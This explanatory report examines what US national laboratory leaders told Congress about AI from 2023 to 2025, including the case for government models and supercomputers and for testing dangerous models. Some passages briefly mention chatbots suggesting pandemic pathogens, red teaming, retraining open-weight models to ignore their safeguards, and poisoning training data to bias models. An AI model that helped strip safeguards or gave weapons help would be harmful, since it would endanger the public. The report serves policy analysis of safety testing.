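# What US national laboratory leaders told Congress about artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2025

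## The laboratories, the witnesses and the hearings

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns and funds 17 national laboratories, which grew out of the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. Between September 2023 and February 2025, directors and senior computing managers from these laboratories testified at at least five congressional hearings that dealt wholly or partly with artificial intelligence (AI). They argued that the government needs its own AI models and computers, that the laboratories should test powerful models for dangers to national security, and that Congress should fund a large DOE programme, which the department had proposed in 2023 as Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). The weight these arguments deserve depends partly on who employs the witnesses and on what a hearing allows a witness to do.

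### The laboratories

Besides its work on energy, DOE is the federal government's largest supporter of research in the physical sciences, according to *Chairman Manchin's Opening Statement During a Full Committee Hearing* (Manchin, 2023). Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who then chaired the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, said the laboratories had a workforce of more than 70,000 and 34 "user facilities". These are large installations, such as X-ray sources and supercomputers, that outside scientists can use for their own research.

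The laboratories answer to different parts of the department. Its Office of Science pays for open basic research and oversees Argonne, near Chicago, and Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, among others. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for nuclear weapons and three laboratories: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. A few laboratories concentrate on applied energy research. John Wagner, who directs one of them, Idaho National Laboratory, described the group to a House subcommittee on 12 February 2025 (transcript in House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *From Transformative Science to Technological Breakthroughs*, 2025).

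Office of Science laboratories and weapons laboratories can differ widely in how open they are to foreign nationals, as an exchange at the same hearing showed. Representative Pat Harrigan asked the four directors present how many Chinese citizens worked at or visited their sites. Paul Kearns of Argonne, an Office of Science laboratory with nearly 4,000 employees, reported about 700 foreign nationals, a few hundred of them from China. Argonne's X-ray source alone serves more than 7,000 outside researchers a year. Thom Mason of Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory where some 18,000 people work, reported about 100 from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran combined. Livermore, also a weapons laboratory, keeps its classified research on separate networks that no foreign national may use, according to its director, Kimberly Budil. Witnesses from Los Alamos and from Oak Ridge, an Office of Science laboratory,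 may therefore have rather different work in mind when they ask for AI for "science and security".

The two kinds of laboratory have computing in common. Kearns named Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and El Capitan at Livermore as the three fastest supercomputers in the world at the time. All three are exascale machines, able to perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. They also contain graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train most large AI models. According to the directors, El Capitan has about 44,000 GPUs and Aurora has about 60,000.

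### Contractors under DOE direction

DOE owns the laboratories, but contractors run all of them except the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which has federal staff. The director of a contractor-run laboratory is therefore not a government official, although this is easy to miss. FedScoop's *National lab official highlights role of government datasets in AI work* called Jennifer Gaudioso, who directs Sandia's computing research centre, "a top federal official".

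Mason gave the House the plainest account of the arrangement. Representative Andrea Salinas asked what the laboratories would do if staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the new administration's cost-cutting team, wanted access to their internal systems. Mason replied that the laboratories take direction from DOE. The department issues orders, which become part of the contract, and the laboratory must comply. Salinas asked what would happen if someone told a laboratory to skip the security rules. Mason answered that those rules still stood and that changing them would take direction from a contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government.

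Mason was talking about computer security, and nobody at the hearing suggested that directors must clear their criticisms with the department. But the directors get their contracts, budgets and instructions from the department, so they have little reason to criticize it in public, and their testimony is consistent with that. The subcommittee's chairman, Randy Weber, asked whether DOE had failed to release even a kilogram of a reactor fuel that Congress had ordered it to supply by September 2024. Wagner said he would defer to the department, then conceded that this was "probably correct". The directors were more forthcoming about events on their own sites. Kearns reported that the administration's freeze on certain funds had halted about $37 million of research at Argonne, the work of about 140 people. Budil reported the loss of $7 million for a project on the electricity grid, but none of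 the four directors said the freeze was wrong.

Witnesses also seem to fit their language to the administration in office. *Testimony of Dr. Georgia Tourassi* (Tourassi, 2024), written by Oak Ridge's head of computing during the Biden administration, began its examples of AI at work with climate modelling. A year later, weeks after President Trump signed an order called "Unleashing American Energy", the Idaho director's written statement was titled *Leveraging the Department of Energy National Laboratories to Unleash American Energy Dominance* (Wagner, 2025). Two statements from two laboratories prove little, and Tourassi said that the views were her own.

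The contract relationship also affects testimony about money. The President proposes a budget, and department officials defend it before Congress. Hruby (2024), the NNSA administrator, presented the agency's request to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Jill Hruby*. When senators from both parties objected in June 2025 to planned cuts at the laboratories, Energy Secretary Chris Wright had to answer them, as Zhang (2025) reported for FYI, the science policy news service of the American Institute of Physics. Laboratory witnesses tend to describe the scale of effort they want and leave the dollar amount to others. Stevens (2023), Argonne's associate director for computing, called for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in his written statement, *Testimony of Rick Stevens*, but neither he nor Tourassi gave a figure.

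### How a hearing works

A committee chooses a subject and invites witnesses. Each witness submits a written statement of any reasonable length and then has about five minutes to speak. Members question the panel in turn, usually for five minutes each. Afterwards they may send further questions in writing, and the committee prints the answers with the transcript. In February 2025 the House subcommittee kept its record open for ten days, and Kearns supplied written answers. The Joint Economic Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024) records that Gaudioso answered written questions from Senator Mark Kelly after she testified in June 2024.

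The hearing format leaves little time to test an argument. The February 2025 session lasted under two hours, with four witnesses and thirteen members asking questions. Besides AI, it also covered reactor fuel, frozen grants, Chinese researchers, diversity offices and fentanyl. Representative Deborah Ross had about a minute left when she asked how AI infrastructure could serve both science and the public. Mason spent most of that minute on electricity supply, and Budil had time for only one sentence.

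Secrecy also limited what witnesses could say. Asked about detecting fentanyl at the border, Mason said that he had something relevant but could not discuss it in an open forum. The same must be true of much of what the weapons laboratories know about AI, so members have to take some claims on trust unless they arrange a closed briefing. For anyone assessing the laboratories' case, the written statements matter more than the oral ones, because Stevens had eight pages and Tourassi twelve to set out their reasons. The members' questions are useful mainly for showing what worried them.

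Many of those members already supported the laboratories. Representative Chuck Fleischmann, whose district includes Oak Ridge, chairs the House subcommittee that writes DOE's budget and called the laboratories "a national treasure". Representative Bill Foster, who has Argonne in his district, joined the same hearing as a guest and urged colleagues to protect the laboratories' budgets. The questioning still had some value, and Harrigan's was pointed, but a warm reception from supporters is weak evidence that an argument has survived scrutiny.

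### The town halls and the 2023 report

Laboratory witnesses repeated one another because they drew on the same piece of work. Stevens told the Senate that he and colleagues had organised seven "town hall" meetings on AI over four years. The meetings brought together more than 1,300 scientists and engineers from all 17 laboratories, more than 30 universities and dozens of companies. The organisers asked them how advanced AI might develop over the next ten years and what it could do for scientific research, energy technology and national security.

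The meetings led to a report, *AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, produced by six laboratories. Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk said it was released in May 2023, according to Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*. *Manchin Seeks to Expand DOE Role in AI Research* (Taylor, 2023) identifies Stevens as a lead author. Manchin named six laboratories whose findings on AI his committee would examine: Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley, from the open half of the system under the Office of Science, and Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, from the classified half under the NNSA.

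Tourassi summarised the report for the House. The scientific uses of AI it proposed included analysing the large volumes of data from user facilities and designing new materials. In energy, it proposed using AI to help run electricity grids and control fusion reactions. In security, AI would support work on nuclear non-proliferation, cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and emergency response. The report also identified research needed to make AI safer, more reliable and more energy-efficient. The laboratories then worked together on a roadmap for FASST, built around research centres that would each span several laboratories. The work would include AI that writes software and foundation models for scientific discovery, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses.

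Turk presented FASST to the Senate as the department's proposal and said that it rested partly on the six-laboratory report. The case for it therefore came partly from the laboratories it would fund. Their staff ran the meetings and wrote the report, the department turned the report into a programme, and a Senate committee invited a lead author to explain it.

None of this makes the report wrong. Fusion researchers are best able to say what AI could do for fusion research, and the 1,300 participants brought broad expertise. That expertise is weaker support for the claim that DOE should get the money. The organisers asked how AI could serve DOE's missions, and participants in a meeting on that question were unlikely to conclude that a university consortium, another agency or a commercial supplier would do the job better. Stevens told senators that the "consensus" was of an enormous opportunity,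 which is roughly what one would expect from people who had chosen to attend. Hearing the message from Argonne, then Oak Ridge, then Sandia also adds less than it might appear to, because much of it repeated the same collective judgement.

The National Laboratory Directors Council, a standing body, also helps the directors speak together. Budil (2023), in *House Science, Space & Technology Committee Testimony*, told the House in February 2023 that she represented her fellow directors as the council's chair. Wagner was chair when he testified two years later.

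### The hearings, September 2023 to December 2025

Four people testified on the first panel, on 7 September 2023, according to the witness list in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Full Committee Hearing to Examine Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Turk spoke for the department (Turk, 2023, *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk*), and Stevens presented the laboratories' view. Anna Puglisi, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was the outside policy analyst, and Turk thanked her for testimony that could help DOE protect its research. The committee's senior Republican, John Barrasso, shared that concern and worried about Chinese nationals at the laboratories. Andrew Wheeler of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, represented industry.

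No developer of the leading commercial models testified, although Stevens's case depended partly on what such models could not do for DOE. No science agency other than DOE testified either, even though Manchin warned in his opening statement against "duplicative new programs at other agencies". The National Science Foundation would have been the obvious choice, and it might well have disagreed.

At a later hearing, on AI and economic growth, Gaudioso appeared before the Joint Economic Committee, whose members come from both chambers. Tech Policy Press' *Joint Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth* (2024) lists her fellow witnesses: Brian Miller of the American Enterprise Institute, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University. Sandia Lab News (2024) reported that she stressed DOE's data and supercomputers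 to this more general audience as the laboratories' main assets.

The Senate energy committee returned to the subject on 12 September 2024, now with a FASST bill before it. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge testified alongside Helena Fu, who ran DOE's office for emerging technologies, and Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures. Charles McMillan, a former director of Los Alamos, was also due to testify, but Manchin opened the session by announcing that he had died in a car accident the week before, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025). McMillan could presumably have spoken more freely than a serving director.

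| Date | Committee | Laboratory witness and role | Main request or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2023 | Senate Energy and Natural Resources | Rick Stevens, associate laboratory director for computing, Argonne | A DOE effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AI for science, energy and security |
| 6 February 2024 | House Science, two subcommittees jointly | Georgia Tourassi, associate laboratory director for computing, Oak Ridge | Investment in basic as well as applied AI research, coordinated among agencies |
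| 4 June 2024 | Joint Economic Committee | Jennifer Gaudioso, director of the Center for Computing Research, Sandia | A leading role for DOE's data and supercomputers in future AI work |
| 12 September 2024 | Senate Energy and Natural Resources | Shaun Gleason, director of science-security initiative integration, Oak Ridge | Subject: bills on AI (including FASST), quantum computing and cybersecurity |
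| 12 February 2025 | House Science, Energy Subcommittee | John Wagner, director, Idaho | General support for the laboratories; AI one priority among several |
| | | Thom Mason, director, Los Alamos | A national AI initiative, with classified computing and places to test new AI |
| | | Paul Kearns, director, Argonne | Renewed investment in laboratory facilities and expertise, for AI and other technologies |
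| | | Kimberly Budil, director, Livermore | Sustained funding for major facilities, including supercomputers and fusion lasers |

On 10 December 2025 the department made the case itself, at a House science committee hearing on the Genesis Mission. The administration had launched this DOE-led national programme on AI for science the month before. Darío Gil, DOE's Under Secretary for Science and a former director of IBM's research division, testified for the department (Gil, 2025, *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil*). He was the only witness, according to Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that covers congressional hearings.

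## The case for government AI models and computers

When Stevens testified in September 2023, any laboratory could already pay to use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model. In his written statement, he asked why DOE should not simply do that. He wrote that researchers should use commercial systems as much as possible, wherever these were the best tool and their open nature was not a problem. He also wrote that the laboratories should adopt versions that protected users' data better as companies released them. But he thought no commercial system would do for the remaining work, and he gave three reasons: data, reliability and security.

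### Why GPT-4 would not be enough

Stevens's first reason was that commercial systems would "never be deeply trained" on the quantity and variety of data that DOE laboratories manage. By his account, DOE held thousands of times more scientific data than the largest models had been trained on. The data came from experiments and computer simulations in dozens of fields. A model such as GPT-4 is trained mainly on text, so its training data may include every published paper about an X-ray experiment but none of the detector readings behind them. Stevens wanted models trained on such readings as well, and for national security work he wanted models that could handle classified data.

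The comparison of volumes is weaker than it sounds, because the number of bytes does not show how much a model could learn from them. A simulation can produce vast amounts of data that a short program could generate again, and a detector may record thousands of nearly identical images. Stevens had a stronger argument about the kind of data, since little of it resembles the text on which companies had built their products.

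Reliability mattered because the intended uses included analysing scientific data, informing critical decisions and operating systems on which lives depend. For these, Stevens wanted models whose training data the laboratories knew and whose outputs they could check on a large scale. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so a scientist who tested it on a known problem could not be sure whether the model had worked out the answer or memorised it. A laboratory that trains its own model avoids that problem, but the model may still be unreliable. According to Tech Policy Press' transcript, Gaudioso told the Joint Economic Committee in June 2024 that research into what makes a model trustworthy was still at an early stage. This limitation applies to both government and commercial models.

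On security, Stevens argued that the laboratories needed the most powerful models inside "secure enclaves", closed computer systems where staff could develop, use and evaluate them. Some would also run experiments through direct connections to robotic laboratories and supercomputers. These needs are a good reason for the government to control the computers that run the models, but a much weaker reason for it to build the models, because a company could in principle hand over copies.

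### A thousand people and the Manhattan Project

Stevens thought building a foundation model for science would take more than a few research groups working on it part-time. The world's leading AI groups, he wrote, had about 1,000 researchers and developers working on a small number of models, and even they needed a year or so for each major one. The first training run often took months. Refining the model, evaluating it and making it safer took many more months, as did preparing versions for particular purposes. Developers then deployed the model and kept adjusting it as people used it. The benefit would be that a single foundation model for science could support hundreds or thousands of applications.

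Stevens cited the Manhattan Project as a precedent, describing it as the country's first use of thousands of scientists and engineers, at centres across the nation, to finish an enormous scientific task very quickly. He wanted similar scale and investment. According to Rev's transcript of his spoken testimony, he called DOE the only agency with "all the resources under one roof" and proposed a decade of work towards what some might call "an artificial general intelligence for science". He added that private industry and universities would have to be partners.

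The comparison is reasonable as a description of the organisation required, but it misleads about the government's position. The government had no commercial competitors in building the atomic bomb in 1942, whereas by 2023 several companies already had the teams that Stevens described and were hiring. Turk acknowledged at the same hearing that the private sector could pay "an awful lot more". He hoped that the world's fastest computers would attract talent anyway, and he noted that the laboratories have more freedom over employment than the civil service. He may be right, but a workforce of 70,000 is no substitute for 1,000 people experienced in training very large models, and Stevens wrote that relatively few institutions had such teams.

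### The machines

The laboratories' best evidence was the computers they had already built or were about to finish. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, started up in 2022 and performs 1.2 billion billion calculations a second, according to Tourassi. She told the House that the laboratory had multiplied its computing power by 500 in a decade while its energy use rose only fourfold. Aurora, with roughly 60,000 GPUs, and El Capitan, with 44,000, followed. Budil told the House in 2025 that El Capitan was 20 times as powerful as Livermore's previous machine.

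An exascale supercomputer is a good deal faster at AI than its ranking suggests. The usual rankings time calculations carried to about 16 decimal digits, which simulations of physics often need. Training an AI model requires far less precision, and chips work much faster at lower precision. *Argonne Earth Systems Model for Reliable and Skillful Predictions*, or *AERIS* (2025), describes an AI model that Argonne researchers trained on Aurora. It gives the peak speed of one of the machine's GPUs as 45 trillion operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic and 458 trillion in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. The companies' machines are also faster at lower precision, and most of them never appear in the rankings.

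Most of Tourassi's examples of what the laboratories had done with this computing power were specialised models with millions or billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Two of the projects were useful and did not require anything like GPT-4. In one, a team used Frontier to build tools for the National Cancer Institute that help state registries report new cases faster and more accurately. The registries hold sensitive health records, which is a fair argument for using a trusted public computer. In the other, a team searched 18 million scientific publications for links among symptoms, diseases and treatments in under 12 minutes.

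Oak Ridge had also prepared for models of that class. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 trillion bytes. An Aurora GPU has 128 billion bytes of memory, so holding the model would take 16 of them, and training needs several times more space for intermediate results. The software therefore has to divide the model among many GPUs and keep them all busy. Tourassi reported that an Oak Ridge team had tested ways of doing this on 1,024 and then 3,072 of Frontier's more than 9,400 nodes, or groups of processors. The team ran only the initial stages of training. According to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, Gleason told senators in September 2024 that Oak Ridge had worked with the chipmaker AMD and with Microsoft on software that can train a trillion-parameter model on Frontier.

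This was real engineering, but neither witness reported a finished model of that size, let alone one that performed well. One of the partners, Microsoft, was OpenAI's main backer, so even the software offered as evidence of public capability came partly from the private sector.

Gaudioso's favourite result also came from work with a company, Cerebras, which makes a single processor out of a whole wafer of silicon. She told the Joint Economic Committee that Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos had worked with Cerebras to simulate the movement of atoms on that processor 179 times faster than the world's leading supercomputer could. The result supports her argument that laboratories and companies innovate well together. But it concerned a physics simulation, and it does little to show that a general-purpose exascale machine is the best tool for every job.

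### How long Aurora would need

A rough estimate of how far the hardware could have taken Stevens's plan can start with a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. That was a very large training run by the standards of the time, and President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required developers to report to the government above that threshold. *AERIS* reports that Aurora has 10,624 nodes with six GPUs each, or 63,744 GPUs, which is consistent with the "about 60,000" that Kearns gave Congress.

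- Number of GPUs: 10,624 × 6 = 63,744
- Peak speed: 63,744 × 4.58 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 2.92 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second
- Speed at 30% utilisation: 0.30 × 2.92 × 10<sup>19</sup> ≈ 8.76 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second
- Training time: 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (8.76 × 10<sup>18</sup>) ≈ 11.4 million seconds, or about 132 days

The 30% is an assumption. GPUs in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so no run reaches the peak. At 40% the job would take 99 days, and at 20% it would take 198.

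On paper, Aurora could have trained a model of this size in four or five months. That supports Stevens's case, since it makes a public effort plausible in terms of raw computing. But the calculation gives one project the whole machine for those months, which would displace the fusion, materials and climate researchers Aurora is meant to serve. Argonne's staff would also have to adapt and test a great deal of code before reaching even 30%, because Aurora's GPUs come from Intel and most AI developers write for Nvidia's. The calculation also leaves out failed runs, the smaller experiments that precede a large run, the months of refinement that Stevens described, the computing needed to let thousands of scientists use the result, and the 1,000 people needed for the work.

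The largest commercial clusters of 2026 are far bigger than Aurora. Elon Musk said in July 2025 that Colossus 2, his AI company's site in Memphis, would have 550,000 chips in its first batch. Each of these Nvidia chips is about five times as fast as an Aurora GPU at 16-bit arithmetic. Together they have more than 40 times Aurora's peak speed, and at the same utilisation they would finish the job in about three days. Aurora could have supported a serious attempt at a leading model in 2023, but not in 2026.

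### Making the data "AI-ready"

Even if companies had more computing, the laboratories had their own data, which Gaudioso made the centre of her testimony. She said that ChatGPT and similar models draw on material from the internet, and that the laboratories could build far better scientific models from DOE's data. A chemist by training, she imagined a chemistry model as a student intern who had absorbed all the trusted knowledge in the field and could spot connections that no human would.

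She also said that the data needs work first. According to Tech Policy Press, she said the scientists who produced it understand what it means and can organise it into "AI ready" form. A file of detector readings is nearly useless to a model without a record of what the sample was, how hot it was, how the instrument was calibrated and which runs failed. Two laboratories may also store the same measurement in different units and formats. Someone who understands the experiments has to resolve these problems, which is slow work, and few scientists are promoted for it. Stevens had proposed pooling the data in curated repositories with common standards. Fu, the department's witness in September 2024, listed "AI-ready data" among the things FASST would produce.

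The data the laboratories described was not yet in usable form. In *Testimony of Dr. Thomas Mason*, Mason (2025) called DOE's scientific data some of the best in the world but wrote that it "now must be converted" for use in AI. He wrote this 17 months after Stevens had presented the data as the main reason for government models.

Gaudioso said that most of the laboratories' scientific data is public. Companies can therefore use it without asking permission, provided somebody has organized it. The exception is national security data, such as Sandia's work on nuclear weapons and on hypersonic vehicles that re-enter the atmosphere. She wanted to train closed foundation models on that data to shorten the time it takes to design weapons. The argument for a government-controlled model is much stronger for this data, because companies could not ordinarily train commercial products on it lawfully.

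### Borrowing industry's models

By February 2025 the request had changed. Los Alamos had been using AI for several years, and the main lesson, Mason wrote, was that "we are not operating at the required scale" for national security. Private spending on research and development now greatly exceeded the government's. Mason still wanted a national initiative and a lot of money, but to apply the best tools "offered by US industry" to security problems. He expected the laboratories to be an expert and demanding customer, whereas Stevens had expected them to be a primary developer of models for science and security.

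Mason gave the example of Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer built with Nvidia chips. The laboratory had agreed to buy it four years earlier, and Mason thought this was lucky because he doubted he could get one now. Staff first used it for unclassified work, and the results were good enough that Los Alamos decided to move the machine to its classified network. The laboratory then reached an agreement with OpenAI to run the company's models there for all three weapons laboratories.

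The key phrase in Mason's account, as printed by the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, is "raw model weights". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. Ordinary customers don't receive the weights. They send questions over the internet to the company's computers, which send back answers. A weapons designer cannot work this way because the question itself may be secret. With the weights on Venado, designers can use the model without sending anything outside the building.

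This arrangement meets most of Stevens's security requirement without a government-built model. It does less for reliability, because a laboratory can have a model's weights without knowing what data the model was trained on. It is also cheaper for the government than training its own model, since OpenAI's investors had already paid for the training. In arguing for public money, Mason told the House that classified work might not be profitable enough to attract companies, so the government had to supply the secure computers, the prepared data and the staff.

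Some of the difference between the two men may come from their jobs. Stevens works at an open laboratory and has spent his career building computing systems for scientists. Mason runs a weapons laboratory with urgent work and secret data. Mason did not give up on custom models, and he described experimental data as the raw material for training "bespoke" ones. But by asking for industry's best models, he accepted that the best models would come from industry, whereas in 2023 Stevens had hoped that DOE would build the most powerful systems in the world for science.

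### Did companies stay away from DOE's kind of data?

Stevens's "never" was already doubtful when he wrote it. The Protein Data Bank is a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Kearns told the House in 2025 that X-ray sources at Argonne and three other DOE laboratories had supplied about a third of its 180,000 structures. The data was specialised, expensive to collect and carefully curated. Google DeepMind, a commercial laboratory, used it to train AlphaFold, a model that predicts a protein's shape and earned two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Kearns rightly offered the prize as proof of what DOE's facilities contribute. But AlphaFold also shows that a company could train a model very deeply on DOE's kind of data once that data was public and in good order.

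AlphaFold does one thing, and Stevens was writing about general systems like GPT-4, so the example does not refute him outright. Argonne's *AERIS* shows that a laboratory can train a large scientific model on its own exascale machine, Aurora, which is much of what Stevens promised. But AERIS is a weather model trained on a public archive compiled by a European forecasting centre, and Google, Nvidia and Huawei have trained weather models on the same archive. The project is good evidence of Argonne's skill and Aurora's capability, but it does not support the claim that a unique store of DOE data gives the laboratories an advantage.

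General models have meanwhile become useful in specialised science, even without training on a laboratory's own data. In November 2025 OpenAI published case studies of researchers working with GPT-5, its general model at the time, including Brian Spears, a Livermore physicist who used it on the physics of fusion. Such a model has learned from the published literature, and it can work with a laboratory's data or simulation code by writing programs, running them and examining the results. Stevens partly anticipated this in 2023, when he told senators that general models had proved useful in science "maybe a decade earlier than we thought". If a model can consult the data when it needs to, deep training on that data matters less than he supposed, although it may still matter a great deal for raw measurements that no one has described in words.

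Since then, DOE appears to have chosen to work with companies. In October 2025 it announced two AI machines for Argonne with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. Solstice will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and Equinox will have 10,000. DOE also announced two machines for Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery, with AMD. Companies invest in these machines and share their use. The laboratories were right that they needed much larger computers designed for AI, and they are getting them by giving up some of the independence Stevens had wanted.

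Mason, a laboratory director, also offered companies the data. He described a good partnership as one in which the government gets leading models and industry works with the laboratories to train its models "on the best scientific data available in the world". He was recommending to Congress what Stevens had said would never happen. For unclassified data, the obstacle was always more about preparing the data and reaching agreements than about principle. OpenAI's commercial products will not be trained on weapons data. Whether the copy on Venado may be trained on it depends on terms that Mason did not describe to the House.

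## The case for testing dangerous models at the laboratories

Secrecy keeps weapons data out of commercial models, but it also makes it hard for companies to find out whether those models could help someone build a weapon. This problem was the starting point for the laboratories' second argument. In his 2023 statement, Stevens wrote that scientists had so far noticed most new AI models quickly because developers worked openly. He expected some future developers to work in secret, and he warned that a small group with powerful enough AI could create a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. He wanted DOE to help judge what AI models could do, including models companies built.

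### How the argument runs

According to Rev's transcript, Manchin gave the example of a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training tested whether chatbots could help non-experts cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens and given advice on obtaining them. Manchin said that the need for expertise had always protected the public from such attacks, and that AI might remove that protection.

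Puglisi, the outside policy analyst, was the only witness to question how much the exercise proved. She said a lot of biology lies between having a genetic sequence and causing large-scale harm. Her caution was fair, since the students made nothing and the exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine. But the worry has persisted despite that weak evidence. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released a model with extra protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons.

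Turk told senators that industry could not know all the relevant threats, because much of the information belongs to the intelligence agencies and the national security establishment. DOE has its own intelligence branch, and its laboratories already do biodefence work for other agencies. In his written statement, Turk added that companies invest according to their markets and customers, so the government has to deal with harms that fall on everyone else.

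This reasoning fits nuclear weapons best, although Stevens left them off his list of threats. US law treats information on nuclear weapon design as secret, whoever produces it. A company could ask its model about weapon design, but staff without security clearances could not tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. The reasoning is weaker for biology, where researchers publish most of the relevant knowledge and universities employ many of the leading experts. It is also weaker for cybersecurity, where the companies may know as much as the laboratories.

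Stevens counted more than 100 large language models in circulation in China and more than 1,000 in the United States, which he said were too many for people to evaluate by hand. He proposed using supercomputers and other AI systems to evaluate them. Such a system might put thousands of questions to a model and have a second model grade the answers, leaving people to review the doubtful ones. The count exaggerates the problem, because most of those models were small or closely related to one another, and specialists can examine the few most capable ones by hand. Automation is more useful for checking altered copies, since anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to ignore its safeguards.

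Stevens hoped that testers would be able to say a model was safe and "doesn't know how to build a pandemic". No test can fully establish that, because a model that fails one set of questions may succeed with better instructions or with tools its testers did not give it. Stevens also said that nobody in companies, laboratories or universities knew how to make models follow human values reliably, and he asked for basic research on the problem.

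In his written statement, he concluded that DOE, as a "trusted neutral party", could help develop the science of assessing other organisations' models, then make its techniques available to regulators, who would make the rules.

### What the government had tested by September 2024

Some of this work had already begun. Turk said in his 2023 statement that NNSA was working with companies to analyse what their models produced and to develop safeguards. Its laboratories were also studying how AI might shorten the time a country needs to develop a nuclear weapon. President Biden's October 2023 executive order then directed DOE to build tools and testing facilities to judge whether models could contribute to nuclear, chemical, biological and other threats.

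A year after Turk, Fu said NNSA had been evaluating models since before the order, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. NNSA tested both proprietary models and open ones, whose weights anyone can download, and paired data scientists with nuclear and radiological experts to compare the models' abilities. *Testimony of Helena Fu* (Fu, 2024) also lists "red teaming", or deliberately trying to draw harmful abilities out of a model, as part of DOE's work under the order.

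She gave no results, and did not say which models NNSA had tested or whether any had given dangerous help. There may have been good reasons to withhold this in an open hearing, but her testimony shows only that a testing programme existed, not how well it worked.

Senator John Hoeven asked what measures could show who was ahead in AI. Fu cited the order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. Hoeven objected that this was "just an input", and Fu agreed that it was imperfect. Two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in ability if one has better data or a better training method. The order partly accounted for this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Fu suggested looking at a model's training data and usefulness, and she offered NNSA's tests as a way to compare abilities directly. The bill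 before the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee used another measure of size, counting any model with more than a trillion parameters as "frontier AI".

Fu also told senators that DOE was "working on" an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up in 2023 to test advanced models. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), which names Fu as DOE's coordinator, shows that the agreement already existed. Its final signature is dated 22 August, three weeks before the hearing. She may have meant that the details were unsettled, or she may have been waiting for the official announcement on 30 October.

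The memorandum divides the testing by type of threat and by secrecy:

| Threat | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE leads | DOE leads |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce leads; DOE also tests | DOE tests |
| Cyber, autonomy and loss of control | Commerce leads | Not assigned |

This division is sensible, and it gives DOE a narrower role than Stevens's testimony implied. DOE leads only on nuclear and radiological threats, where its knowledge is unique. Its main contribution on chemical and biological threats is the ability to work in secret, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) named classified tests for those threats as a priority. Commerce negotiates on behalf of both departments for access to companies' models.

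### Testing a release and watching an adversary

In February 2025 Mason made a different case for testing under the heading "Guarding Against Technological Surprise", by which he meant that a rival might use AI to develop something the United States had not foreseen. Early in the nuclear era the government could slow the spread of knowledge by classifying research. Now, he wrote, other countries were improving their chips and models despite American restrictions, and in many cases the United States learned of an advance only because the developers wanted it known. He asked for the ability to evaluate new technology quickly in classified settings, and for the laboratories to serve as places to try out AI and prepare countermeasures.

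This differs from testing a company's model before release. A release test needs the developer's cooperation and has to finish before the model goes on sale. If the result is bad, the developer can fix the model or hold it back. An adversary will not cooperate or wait, so the purpose of testing its model is to give warning and prepare a defence. Neutrality matters a great deal when testing a company's model but hardly at all when testing an adversary's, because nobody expects Los Alamos to be neutral between the United States and China.

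Stevens's secret group belongs mostly to the second job. Testing American products would help if the group relied on one of them, but it would miss a model that the group had built itself or adapted from foreign weights. Stevens made a similar point when Senator Angus King asked about labelling AI-generated content, saying that American rules would not bind the many developers abroad.

Open foreign models are an intermediate case, because anyone can test them without permission. In September 2025 the Commerce Department published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable than leading American models and easier to hijack. Commerce did not need a weapons laboratory for this work. Mason's case is stronger for models that an adversary keeps to itself, but the laboratories depend on intelligence agencies to learn which of those models exist. He wrote that the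 best way to avoid surprise "is to get there first". Doing so would show what is possible, but not whether China had done it too.

In September 2024, Gleason also warned of attacks on AI systems themselves. An adversary can fill public websites with false information, and if developers collect it as training data, the model can become biased. He said that Oak Ridge, Los Alamos, Pacific Northwest and Livermore had each set up groups to work on defending AI systems. The laboratories need this skill whatever Congress decides about testing, because they now run a company's models on a classified network.

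### Can the laboratories be neutral?

Stevens called DOE a "trusted neutral party" immediately after writing that its laboratories would be a primary developer of models. He did not explain how DOE could develop models and also judge other developers' models impartially. The laboratories' commercial ties make impartiality harder, because a harsh verdict on an OpenAI model would embarrass a supplier. DOE also has an interest in finding danger, since alarming results would strengthen its case for a larger programme.

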